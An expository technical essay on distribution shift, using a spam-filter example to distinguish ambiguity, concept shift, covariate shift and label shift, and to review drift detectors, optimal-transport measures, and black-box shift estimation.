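Still, ambiguity would have given some warning in deployment 3 if the filter had received the billing method. The 10% rule and the 15% rule classify differently the payment requests that became six times as common. At a tolerance of 12%, only the better rule would remain, so there would be no ambiguity. That rule would also classify most of these messages correctly, so there would be less need for a warning.

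### Cows on sand

Concept shift looks a lot like ambiguity. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both label every training picture correctly. A picture of a cow on sand is novel, because that combination never occurred in training. It is also ambiguous, because the animal rule labels it "cow" and the background rule labels it "camel".

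The people who supply the labels have always gone by the animal, so the meanings of "cow" and "camel" haven't changed. The training data left open whether the labels depended on the animal or the background, and a picture of a cow on sand exposes that ambiguity. But for a model whose only input is the background, such pictures can amount to a concept shift. In training, every picture with sand had the label "camel". If half of the later pictures with sand show cows, P(camel|sand) falls from 1 to 0.5. Ambiguity and concept shift are probably so easy to confuse because a model that has learned the wrong feature fails in the same way as a model whose labels have changed.

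New labels can distinguish the cow case from deployment 3. Sorting by animal makes no mistakes on the old or new cow pictures, and one labeled picture of a cow on sand is enough to rule out sorting by background. In deployment 3, no rule does well on both the training mail and the later mail. The best rule for the later mail is to let everything through, which misclassifies 45% of the training mail. The operator can't fix this by switching to another rule that fitted the training data, because all of those rules now misclassify most payment requests.

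### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has generalized the cow problem as *model splintering*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept past the point where it breaks down. He is concerned about AI systems whose goals made sense in the world they were trained in but may stop making sense as the systems' picture of the world changes.

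Armstrong puts a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, at one end of a continuum and changes in the basic description of the world at the other. For example, "mass" needed a new definition after the move from Newtonian physics to relativity. Some concepts have more than one successor. Physics now defines "temperature" as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, but how hot a day feels also comes directly from the old idea.

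One of his examples is CoinRun, a platform video game in which a program earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" described the reward equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, trained programs tended to ignore it and run to the right. Programs were still rewarded for reaching the coin, so this was an ambiguity and not a concept shift.

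Another example is a classifier that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays, but further analysis showed that it was finding chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. It would be of little use for undiagnosed patients, who would have no drain yet. Unlike a cow on sand, an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung doesn't have to be novel. The training set could include a few such images, which would raise the drain rule's error only slightly and could leave it within the tolerance.

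Unlabeled inputs can show which ambiguities matter. Armstrong describes a task in which each image has one handwritten digit above another, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any single stroke of either digit would also be enough to tell the images apart. If unlabeled images then arrive with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between upper and lower, whereas if the left half of a digit starts to differ from the right half, it is between left and right. The learner can use such images to find out which features no longer vary together, but not which feature the label was meant to follow.

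Armstrong has also linked splintering to leaving the training distribution, and critics have objected. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and then gets a picture of a white cat. The classifier is outside its training distribution, but its features and parameters haven't changed. The critics would keep "splintering" for a change in the learner's own model, which may follow from new inputs or from further learning. They argue that the distinction matters for prevention. One can watch for unfamiliar inputs, but preventing splintering would require controlling how the model changes. Armstrong asked why the distinction was important, given that lessons from either case may apply to the other, and the critics accepted that the remedies might be much the same once something had gone wrong.

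The critics are right that novelty and ambiguity can occur separately, as the mail filter shows. Adding the billing method made some payment requests ambiguous even though no new message had arrived. In deployment 1, the distribution changes but nothing becomes ambiguous.

Armstrong's work also describes cases where the labelers themselves don't know the answer. Staff who have never thought about QR codes may have no settled view on whether a restaurant's unsolicited QR-code menu is spam. More examples of their past decisions wouldn't resolve this, so somebody would have to decide. That decision would define the label for such messages for the first time, rather than change an existing definition.

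### Concept shift outside the shared support

If a message could not occur in training, there is no fact about whether its input-label relation has changed or stayed the same. A concept shift at x is a difference between the training and later values of P(spam | x), and a QR-code message has only the later value. Its training value would be P_train(x, spam) / P_train(x), which is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

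One might hope to fill the gap with a plausible number. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, explain why the training distribution gives no help with this. All it requires of the conditional probabilities is that they add up to the right totals when weighted by P_train(X). If c is the chance that a QR-code message is spam, the total share of spam in training is

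0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + c × 0 = 0.45

and this holds for every c.

Any measure that averages the change over later mail also depends on the free choice of c. Suppose 70% of the QR-code messages in deployment 2 turn out to be spam. Plain messages and payment requests haven't changed, so the average change is 0.4 × |c − 0.7|, which can be anything from 0 to 0.28. Averaging over the training mail instead gives zero, but only because QR-code messages then have no weight.

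In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion for data that arrive over time. A difference between P(Y|x) at two times implies real drift only if x can occur at both, and they call the statement "meaningless" otherwise. Their definition avoids this problem because it counts drift as real when the expected value of some statistic, given the input, varies with time. In deployment 3, the chance that a payment request is spam is 0.8 at one time and 0.3 at the other. If both times have equal weight, the variance is 0.0625, so there is real drift. In deployment 2, QR-code messages occur at only one of the times, so there is only one value and its variance is zero. These messages can't contribute to real drift, whatever their labels are.

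One could object that the relation exists independently of the training data. If the staff follow a written policy, it may already have determined how they would label a QR-code message, and one can reasonably ask whether the policy has changed. But that question is about the policy, not the two distributions, and someone who has only the training data and the later data cannot answer it.

Some methods deal with the problem by restricting the comparison to inputs that both distributions can produce. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* compares the two relations on a shared input distribution, which is proportional to

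P_train(x) P_use(x) / (P_train(x) + P_use(x))

as *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets out. In deployment 2 this shared distribution is half plain messages and half payment requests. QR-code messages get a weight of zero because one of the factors is zero. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* also makes shared support an explicit assumption, to be tested before anyone relies on the result.

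Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures how much a label helps identify which dataset an example came from once the input is known. A QR code is enough to identify a message as later mail, so the label adds nothing and the score for such messages is zero. The easier it is to tell the datasets apart by their inputs, the less change in the relation between input and label the score can detect. Oda therefore treats a low score in such cases as inconclusive, not as evidence of stability, and recommends deferring the decision.

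Predicting outside the support of the training data can make covariate shift look like concept shift. Some existing scores train a model on each dataset, swap the models, and treat the extra errors as a sign that P(Y|X) differs. In Oda's test, P(Y|X) was the same in both datasets throughout, but a score of this type rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as their inputs moved apart, because each model was making errors in a region where it had no data.

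### Pairing inputs by optimal transport

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, take the opposite approach and change the definition so that it covers every input. Instead of comparing the labels of x in training with the labels of the same x in use, they compare x with a nearby partner x′. A technique called optimal transport chooses the partners. One can picture the training mail as heaps of earth, one for each kind of message, which have to become the heaps of the later mail with as little carrying as possible. The plan γ(x, x′) records how much earth goes from x to x′, and the best plan γ* minimizes

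Σ γ(x, x′) d(x, x′) + β H(γ)

Here d is a distance between inputs, H(γ) measures how far the plan departs from pairing inputs at random, and β sets the weight of this second term. With two labels, the new measure of concept shift is the average difference between partners:

Σ γ*(x, x′) |P_train(spam|x) − P_use(spam|x′)|

Partners always come from the supports of their own distributions, so every term is defined. When β is above zero, the best plan is also unique. Chen and Xia prove that the new measure equals the ordinary one if P(X) has not changed, β is zero and each input has a definite label. They extend this result to noisy labels in their 2025 paper.

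The mail filter shows what happens when P(X) does change. With β close to zero, the results are approximately:

| Deployment | Average change at the same input, over later mail | Average difference between partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | No definite value | 0.14, if 70% of QR-code messages are spam |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In deployment 3, the plan pairs each kind of message with itself, and the two measures agree. In deployment 1, plain messages fall from 50% to 20% of mail, so the plan has to pair the surplus 30% with payment requests. The spam rates of the two kinds are 10% and 80%, a difference of 0.7, so the measured concept shift is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is almost as large as the concept shift in deployment 3, even though deployment 1 is a pure covariate shift with no novel messages.

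The result is no better for the QR-code message. In deployment 2, plain messages and payment requests each have a surplus of 20% of mail, all of which goes to QR-code messages. If 70% of these are spam, the result is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. It is the same for any spam rate between 10% and 80%, and higher outside that range. No spam rate would bring it to zero, because QR-code messages would have to match both plain messages and payment requests, whose spam rates differ.

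The pairing also assumes that the distance reflects what matters for the label, and the data alone don't determine which distance does. Suppose the QR-code messages were half invoices, 80% of them spam, and half newsletters, 10% of them spam. A distance based on wording would probably pair the invoices with payment requests and the newsletters with plain messages, and the concept shift would be zero. A distance based on length might pair them the other way round, and the concept shift would be 0.28.

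The 2026 paper's guarantee for estimating the measure from samples assumes that label probabilities change only gradually from one input to the next, which is false for a diagnosis whose probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a cutoff. The estimator compares individual labels rather than probabilities, so label noise inflates the estimate. Two payment requests from the training distribution have different labels 32% of the time, and two plain messages 18% of the time, so the estimate for the mail filter would be about 0.25 even if nothing had shifted. Chen and Xia prove a noise-dependent upper limit on this excess.

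Their measure is still useful for putting an upper limit on a model's error. They prove that the error in use is at most the training error plus a multiple of the covariate shift and a multiple of the new concept shift, provided that the model's output and the loss don't change too abruptly. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much that the 0.21 in deployment 1 comes from a change in the inputs. They tested the bound on a public contest to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their stability, with 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as targets. The estimated bound was mostly just above the actual error. Chen and Xia also conclude that large concept shifts between enzyme families made the contest so hard. This conclusion is less certain, because their measure can count a difference between inputs as a difference in the relation.

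To check whether a label's meaning has changed, it is safer to leave QR-code messages out of the comparison and report their share of the mail. The operator can still have some of them labeled and train the filter on the results. Those labels would show how often such messages are spam now, but no number of them could show that the rate has changed.

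## Detectors that see only inputs

Labels for recent inputs cost money and often arrive late. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimated the cost of monitoring a hate-speech classifier on Twitter by having people label 0.5% of 500 million daily tweets. At one dollar for 50 tweets, the labeling would cost $50,000 a day and take 350 people working 12 hours a day. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reports that the true label may take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

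Many detectors therefore use no labels once the model is in service. They compare recent inputs, or the model's outputs for those inputs, with earlier ones. These input-only detectors can detect a covariate shift, but none can detect a pure concept shift, as a short proof shows.

### Two windows

Most drift detectors compare two samples of the data (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024, *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*). A reference window holds inputs from a period the operator considers stable, and a recent window holds the latest inputs. The detector may first summarize each window, for example by clustering its inputs. It then measures how much the windows differ and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. The limit can be chosen by the user, learned from a stable period, or set by the significance level of a statistical test.

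The reference window can stay fixed at the start of the stream or slide along behind the recent window. In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2022) point out that a sliding reference suits abrupt changes, while a fixed one may be better for gradual changes, which hardly show between two adjacent windows. A larger window averages out more noise but takes longer to fill with new data. Lukats and colleagues found no advice on choosing the window size in any of the publications they reviewed, so the user has to rely on experience or guess. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more generally that any method that works from a sample depends on the window in which the sample was collected.

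### Three ways to compare the windows

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time. For each value v, it finds the share of inputs in each window that are at or below v, written F(v). Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_recent(v)|

With n inputs in each window, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For windows of 1,000 messages, this limit is 0.06. Suppose the mail filter has a single feature, coded 0 for plain messages, 1 for payment requests and 2 for QR-code messages. In deployment 1, plain messages fall from 50% to 20% of mail. The gap at v = 0 is then about 0.30, and the test raises an alarm. (The limit assumes a continuous feature. With only a few distinct values, false alarms are rarer than 5%.)

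Real inputs have many features, and testing each one separately raises the chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) use per-feature tests with this correction as one of their baselines in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*.

Testing features separately also misses any change in how they relate to each other, according to *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025). Suppose that in training, half of all messages have an attachment, half come from strangers, and the two features are unrelated. Later, every message from a stranger has an attachment and no other message does. Both shares are still one half, so neither test finds a difference.

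Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses all the features together. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. Tan and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average k between two reference inputs) + (average k between two recent inputs) − 2 × (average k between a reference input and a recent one)

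If both windows come from the same distribution, pairs drawn across the windows are on average as similar as pairs drawn within them, and the terms cancel. For the mail filter, let k be 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two training messages are of the same kind with probability 0.5, two messages from deployment 1 with probability 0.68, and one message from each with probability 0.5. The result is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To judge whether chance could explain this value, the detector pools the messages, splits them at random into two new windows, and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm if the shuffled windows rarely differ as much as the real ones.

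With the kernel above, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it would also detect the change in attachments. But it compares every input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window size. Tan and colleagues reduce this number by splitting each window into batches and applying a t-test to the distances between batches, which also makes the shuffling unnecessary. If each window has 5,000 inputs split into 50 batches of 100, computing each distance between windows takes a fiftieth as many comparisons.

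The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, compares the windows by training a classifier to tell their inputs apart. It labels the inputs in the reference window "old" and those in the recent window "new". Nobody has to assign these labels by hand because they only record when an input arrived. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the windows are alike. If its score passes a threshold, D3 raises an alarm. In deployment 1, the best classifier labels plain messages old and payment requests new. It classifies 50% of the old messages and 80% of the new ones correctly, for an average accuracy of 65%.

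### A universal detector and streams that evade detection

With enough data, a detector can catch any change in the distribution it observes. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*, proved that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. If an input's arrival time gives no information about its content, there has been no drift. A detector can therefore record when each input arrives and apply a general test of independence. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) had already proposed a detector of this type. The detector keeps one window of time-stamped inputs and uses a kernel to measure whether similar inputs tend to arrive at similar times.

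This method can detect any change in the distribution of the data it receives, without needing to know in advance whether the change will be sudden, gradual or recurring. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues apply the same theorem to inputs alone and to input-label pairs. If the method received time-stamped messages with their labels, it could detect any change in P(X, Y), including a pure concept shift. Without the labels, it can detect only a change in P(X).

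Detectors that compare two windows can't detect every change, even in P(X). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer showed this in 2025 by constructing streams whose changes these detectors miss. Suppose payment requests are common on Mondays and rare on Sundays, and a detector compares each week with the week before. Both windows always contain one Monday and one Sunday, so the weekly cycle never causes an alarm. In general, a detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows of length l misses every change that repeats with period l. A better measure of distance wouldn't help, because the two windows have the same distribution.

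Other window schemes miss other kinds of change. A fixed reference window misses a later cycle of the right length if the cycle's average distribution matches that of the reference period. A reference window that keeps growing can miss changes only if they occur early in the stream and average out to the distribution that holds from then on.

The experiments largely agreed with this theory. They used an MMD test on streams of 1,000 points, with 2,500 shuffles per test and 500 runs per setting, and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. On a periodic stream that changed throughout, a detector with two sliding windows had a smallest p-value of at least 0.27 in 90% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. With a growing reference window, the p-values for the same kind of stream were practically zero.

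An operator can combine detectors with different windows, or test for any change inside a single window, which is immune to this attack according to the paper. The blind spot can also be useful. In a water network, consumption normally follows daily and weekly cycles, and the operator wants an alarm only for a leak. Detectors with one-day windows flagged the weekends, while those with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak.

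### Why a pure concept shift escapes every input-only detector

Let X = (X₁, …, X_N) be all the inputs a detector receives, in order, and let A be the set of input sequences for which it raises an alarm. The chance of an alarm is P(X ∈ A). A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of X, so it does not change P(X ∈ A).

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% will therefore raise an alarm for a pure concept shift 5% of the time. If a shift and no shift are equally likely, it gives the right answer with probability

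½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof uses no property of the detector except that its decision depends on X alone. More messages, a better distance or a cleverer choice of windows can't change the result, and it holds for the universal detector too.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound that also covers changes in the inputs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of X before and after the change, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If both cases are equally likely, then for any input-only detector

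accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

For a single message in deployment 1, δ is 0.3 and the limit is 65%, which matches the accuracy of the best D3 classifier. For 100 messages, δ is close to 1. The training mail would contain about 50 payment requests and the later mail about 80, so counting them would almost always give the right answer. In deployment 3, δ is zero for any number of messages. Sanderink calls the δ = 0 case already folklore in the drift literature.

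The proof requires the distribution of the whole sequence to stay the same, which is a stronger condition than an unchanged P(X) for each message. Suppose payment requests still make up half of all mail but now arrive in bursts. A detector could flag the bursts even though no kind of message has become more common. Sanderink gives the example of stocks that start to move together in a crisis.

The detector must also not receive labels indirectly. If the operator retrains the filter on newly labeled mail, the filter's outputs may change because the labels have changed, and a detector that monitors those outputs could then respond to a concept shift.

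### Confidence, margins and mimicry

Some detectors monitor the deployed model instead of the raw inputs. The model has learned only the old relation between inputs and labels. As long as it stays fixed, its prediction and confidence are both functions of the input, so a detector that uses them still decides from X. The same is true of a detector that uses disagreement among several fixed models.

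Sethi and Kantardzic proposed Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) in 2017. They objected that most label-free detectors raise an alarm for any change in the inputs, including changes that don't affect the classifier's performance. MD3 tracks only the share of inputs in the region where the classifier is uncertain. A support vector machine, for example, places its decision boundary in the middle of a band called the margin, and training favors a wide band with few examples inside it. If the share of inputs in the margin later differs from what was expected after training, drift may have occurred. For classifiers without a margin, such as decision trees, MD3 uses a group of models trained on different subsets of the features.

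For the mail filter, suppose the margin covers predicted spam probabilities from 20% to 80%. Payment requests, at 80%, are just inside it, and plain messages, at 10%, are outside. The share of mail in the margin is 50% in training and 80% in deployment 1. If the upper limit were 75%, neither kind of mail would be in the margin, and MD3 would miss the change in deployment 1.

Sethi and Kantardzic say that MD3 can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)", but it can do so only when those changes also move inputs into or out of the margin. In deployment 3, the filter's scores are the same as in training, so half the mail is still in the margin.

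STUDD, the method of Cerqueira and colleagues, uses two models. The deployed model, or teacher, is trained on labeled data. A second model, the student, is then trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the same inputs. After deployment, both models classify every new input, and STUDD records how often the student fails to match the teacher. Standard methods for monitoring error rates can treat these mismatches as errors, so they need no true labels for the new inputs. One such method, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up deviations from the usual error rate and raises an alarm when the total grows too large.

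STUDD can detect when the student copies the teacher badly, which may happen on inputs unlike those in the student's training set. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can detect only changes in P(X). STUDD can also miss some of those. With only two familiar kinds of message, a student could easily learn to match the filter on both. It would then still match the filter perfectly in deployment 1, whatever the proportions, and STUDD would detect no change. In deployment 2, STUDD would detect the change only if the student and the filter happened to classify QR-code messages differently.

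For the other detectors, the results in the four deployments would be as follows, apart from random variation in the samples:

| Deployment | Largest gap (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | MMD² | Best accuracy at telling old from new (D3) | Share of mail in the margin (MD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mail, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1: more payment requests | 0.30 | 0.18 | 65% | 80% |
| 2: QR-code messages arrive | 0.40 | 0.24 | 70% | 30% or 70%, depending on the score the filter gives them |
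| 3: payment requests mostly genuine | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5: more spam of both kinds | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The alarms are a poor indicator of how much harm a shift does. In deployment 1, all four detectors would raise an alarm, although the filter's error rate rises only from 15% to 18%. None would raise one in deployment 3, where the error rate rises to 40%.

### Benchmarks and experiments

*Failing Loudly* (2019), by Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton, is an early comparison of such detectors. They altered images or changed the mix of classes, and found that two-sample tests worked best on the outputs of an already trained classifier, which reduce each image to a few numbers. Both changes alter P(X), so the comparison favored methods that detect such shifts.

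Lukats and colleagues tested which detectors work on real data streams. They found 61 publications, but only ten described a method that met their criteria, which included needing no labels and being described precisely enough to program. They excluded three that were too slow or depended on chance, and ran the other seven on eleven real-world streams. Depending on the measure of success, they recommended three detectors. One was D3. Another, the Image-Based Drift Detector, measures the mean squared deviation between the windows. The third, Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood, fits a mixture of bell curves to one window and checks how well the other matches it.

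The ranking is weak evidence of how well these detectors find concept shift. Lukats and colleagues knew the timing of changes in only one of the eleven streams. For the rest, they relied on indirect measures such as the accuracy of a classifier working alongside the detector, which is known to favor detectors that raise more alarms. A detector could therefore score well by prompting frequent updates to the classifier, whether or not anything had changed. The researchers also write that detectors of this type cannot find a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) changes too.

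A preprint by Sanderink, who works on trading models, separates the two kinds of shift more clearly. Sanderink used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs damaged by 19 types of corruption, such as noise or blur, at five levels of severity, which gives 95 batches of 10,000 images each. An image classifier had reached 93.88% accuracy on the undamaged pictures. A second model estimated how large the classifier's error was likely to be on each image, and Sanderink averaged these estimates over each batch.

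The average was a good predictor of which batches the classifier could no longer handle. Sanderink counted 78 batches as broken, meaning that the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were, was more than twice its loss on clean images. The average's AUROC, the ranking score used in the sepsis study, was 0.955. A simpler score for how unusual the images were did slightly better, at 0.961, which suggests that detecting changed images was enough for this task.

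For the comparison, Sanderink kept the 10,000 undamaged images unchanged and applied 95 random permutations to their labels. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.458 to 16.260, but the second model's average estimate was identical every time, and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. This result was guaranteed because the second model never receives the labels. The AUROC therefore illustrates the proof but isn't independent evidence for it.

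Seven other label-free methods, including average confidence and disagreement between two models, showed the same contrast. They scored 0.998 or 0.999 at recognizing low-accuracy batches when the images were damaged, and 0.500 when only the labels changed. A monitor that received the true labels scored 1.000 in both cases.

In another single-author preprint, Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million consumer loans from 11 years of Lending Club data. Four monitors tracked the input features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Artificially corrupting the features moved them strongly. Changing only the labels moved none of them in any period, which was again unavoidable because the monitors don't use labels.

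### Whether changed relations usually move the inputs

Defenders of input-only detectors can accept all of this and still argue that pure concept shifts are rare. The world seldom changes in only one respect, so a change in the relation between inputs and labels usually comes with a change in the inputs. An input-only detector cannot check this assumption.

Some evidence supports this assumption. Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six datasets to which they had added drift and four from cybersecurity. They report that it performed about as well as a detector with access to all the labels and raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features. Cerqueira and colleagues found STUDD competitive with other methods, including supervised ones, on 19 data streams. The assumption is plausible in security, where attackers often have to change what they send to evade a filter.

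Sanderink's main study, of a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks by expected return, supports the opposite conclusion. The model's rankings lost their predictive value in 2021 and 2024. Over 1,865 trading days, the average estimated error across stocks identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while an index built mainly from the results of earlier rankings reached about 0.72.

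This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it may seem, because a low score for one detector doesn't show that the inputs stayed the same. According to Sanderink's own analysis, an average over fewer than 100 stocks that move together is noisy, so it could miss a real change in the inputs. The preprint's table of crises also puts the VIX, an index of expected volatility, at around the 95th percentile on average during both episodes, although Sanderink writes that the failures left no trace in market volatility. Sanderink also chose the stocks with hindsight.

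None of these studies measures, across a representative set of real deployments, how often a change in the relation between inputs and labels also changes the inputs. The frequency probably depends on the cause. A spammer who changes tactics sends different messages, but a committee can redefine a diagnosis without affecting any patient's measurements, as the 2017 hypertension guideline did. The assumption that a changed relation will show up in the inputs is therefore least safe when the meaning of a label changes.

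Inputs also often change without doing much harm. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues' study of supply-chain models, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but no difference mattered in practice. Large samples make such results likely. With a million messages in each window, the test's alarm threshold falls to 0.002, so a drop in plain messages from 50% to 49.7% would usually set off an alarm. In the loan data, ordinary changes over the years pushed Solozobov's combined severity score to its maximum in later periods.

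Even when the inputs change along with the relation, an alarm doesn't show that the relation has changed. Suppose payment requests rise to 80% of mail, as in deployment 1. If 80% of them are still spam, the filter misclassifies 18% of messages. If only 30% are spam, it misclassifies 58%. The messages are the same in both cases, so every input-only detector behaves the same way. Solozobov's experiment included two such scenarios, in which the loan features changed identically but the labels changed in only one. To infer the new relation from unlabeled inputs, an operator needs a further assumption, such as that P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

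## Label shift: inferring a changed relation from unlabelled data

If P(X|Y) has stayed the same, an operator can work out the new P(Y|X) without new labels. Deployment 4 meets this condition because spam there has become rarer, but its make-up and definition have not changed.

### How the relation changes in deployment 4

Payment requests make up 8/9 of spam and 2/11 of legitimate mail. When spam falls from 45% to 20% of all mail, their share of the total becomes

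P(payment) = 8/9 × 0.20 + 2/11 × 0.80 = 0.178 + 0.145 = 0.323

The same sum with 0.45 and 0.55 gives the 50% in the training mail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a payment request is spam is now

P(spam | payment) = 0.178 / 0.323 = 0.55

In training, 80% of payment requests were spam. That share is now lower but still more than half, so marking payment requests as spam is still the best rule. The chance that a plain message is spam falls from 10% to 3.3%, but the filter's overall error rate rises from 15% to 16.8%.

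One can also measure how much of this shift lies in the relation. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if a distribution has not changed and grows with the size of the change. It adds up along both factorisations of the joint distribution:

KL(X, Y) = KL(Y|X) + KL(X) = KL(X|Y) + KL(Y)

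In deployment 4, KL(X|Y) is zero and KL(Y) is 0.138. In the other factorisation, the 0.138 splits into 0.064 for the inputs and 0.074 for the relation. Unlabelled mail shows only the change in the inputs, but under label shift that is enough to calculate the change in the relation.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a hypothetical pneumonia classifier. It is trained in August and flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, but in January it flags 5%. Counting the flagged patients doesn't give the current rate of pneumonia, because the classifier misses some cases and raises false alarms. Their method, black-box shift estimation, corrects for these errors. For the mail filter, it has three steps:

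1. On labeled training messages that the filter did not learn from, measure how often it flags each label. It flags 88.9% of spam (the hit rate) and 18.2% of legitimate mail (the false-alarm rate).
2. Run the filter on the new, unlabeled mail and record the share it flags, which is 32.3%.
3. Find the spam rate s that would produce this share:

0.323 = 0.889 s + 0.182 (1 − s)

s = (0.323 − 0.182) / (0.889 − 0.182) = 0.20

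With more than two labels, the rates form a confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that the classifier predicts label i when the true label is j. The shares of predicted labels equal C times the shares of true labels, so multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of C recovers the true ones. The operator can then apply Bayes' rule to get the 55%, or retrain the filter on the old messages, weighting each by the new frequency of its label divided by the old frequency. The weights are 0.44 for spam and 1.45 for legitimate mail.

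The method requires three conditions, the most important being that P(X|Y) has not changed. The old hit and false-alarm rates then still hold, because the filter's verdict depends only on the message. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which for two labels means that the hit and false-alarm rates differ. Finally, every label in the new data must have occurred in training, because the matrix has no column for a new class.

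The classifier itself can be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new messages, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.707, the difference between the two rates, gives 2.1 points for the spam rate. If the filter flagged 55% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, the standard error would be about 16 points. (Both figures leave out any error in the measured rates.)

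Buck and Gart used the correction in epidemiology in 1966, long before its use in machine learning, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, instead looked for the label frequencies under which the new inputs are most likely. Their procedure averages the classifier's probabilities over the new data, takes the average as the new label frequency, adjusts every probability to it by Bayes' rule, and repeats. For the mail in deployment 4, the successive estimates are 32.6%, 26.9%, 24.0% and 22.4%, eventually settling at 20%. This method relies on the classifier's probabilities being right, whereas black-box shift estimation needs only the confusion matrix.

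In experiments, both kinds of correction did well. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) compared several versions on five datasets, one of them spam e-mail, with 300 labeled examples each. The corrected estimates were generally closer to the truth than a plain count of flagged items, except when the label frequencies had hardly changed. Lipton and colleagues got accurate estimates on images of handwritten digits. However, both studies created the shift by resampling each class, which guaranteed that P(X|Y) stayed fixed, as the methods assume. The experiments therefore tested the methods only under that assumption and didn't measure how often it holds.

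### Another reading of the same mail

Suppose the operator of deployment 4 believes that P(Y|X) is what has stayed fixed. Payment requests have become rarer, perhaps because businesses send fewer invoices, but 80% of them are still spam. The spam rate is then

0.8 × 0.323 + 0.1 × 0.677 = 0.326

This is the covariate-shift reading, and it fits the unlabeled mail as well as label shift does. (It is a coincidence that 32.6% is so close to the 32.3% of messages flagged.)

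| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Payment requests, share of mail | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Spam among payment requests | 55% | 80% |
| Spam among plain messages | 3.3% | 10% |
| Spam in all mail | 20% | 32.6% |
| Filter's error rate | 16.8% | 13.2% |

The operator can observe only the top row. The values in the other rows depend on the assumption. Under one assumption the filter has become worse than it was in training, and under the other it has become better.

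The 32.6% is also the first estimate in the procedure of Saerens and colleagues, which starts from the old probabilities. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, who was interested in forecasting loan defaults, proved that with two labels the covariate-shift estimate lies between the old rate and the label-shift estimate:

covariate-shift estimate = (1 − R²) × old rate + R² × label-shift estimate

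R² is the variance of the classifier's probabilities in training divided by the variance of the labels. For the mail filter it is 0.495, so 32.6% lies about halfway between 45% and 20%. If the shift is really a label shift, the covariate-shift estimate understates the change, and by more when the inputs predict the label poorly.

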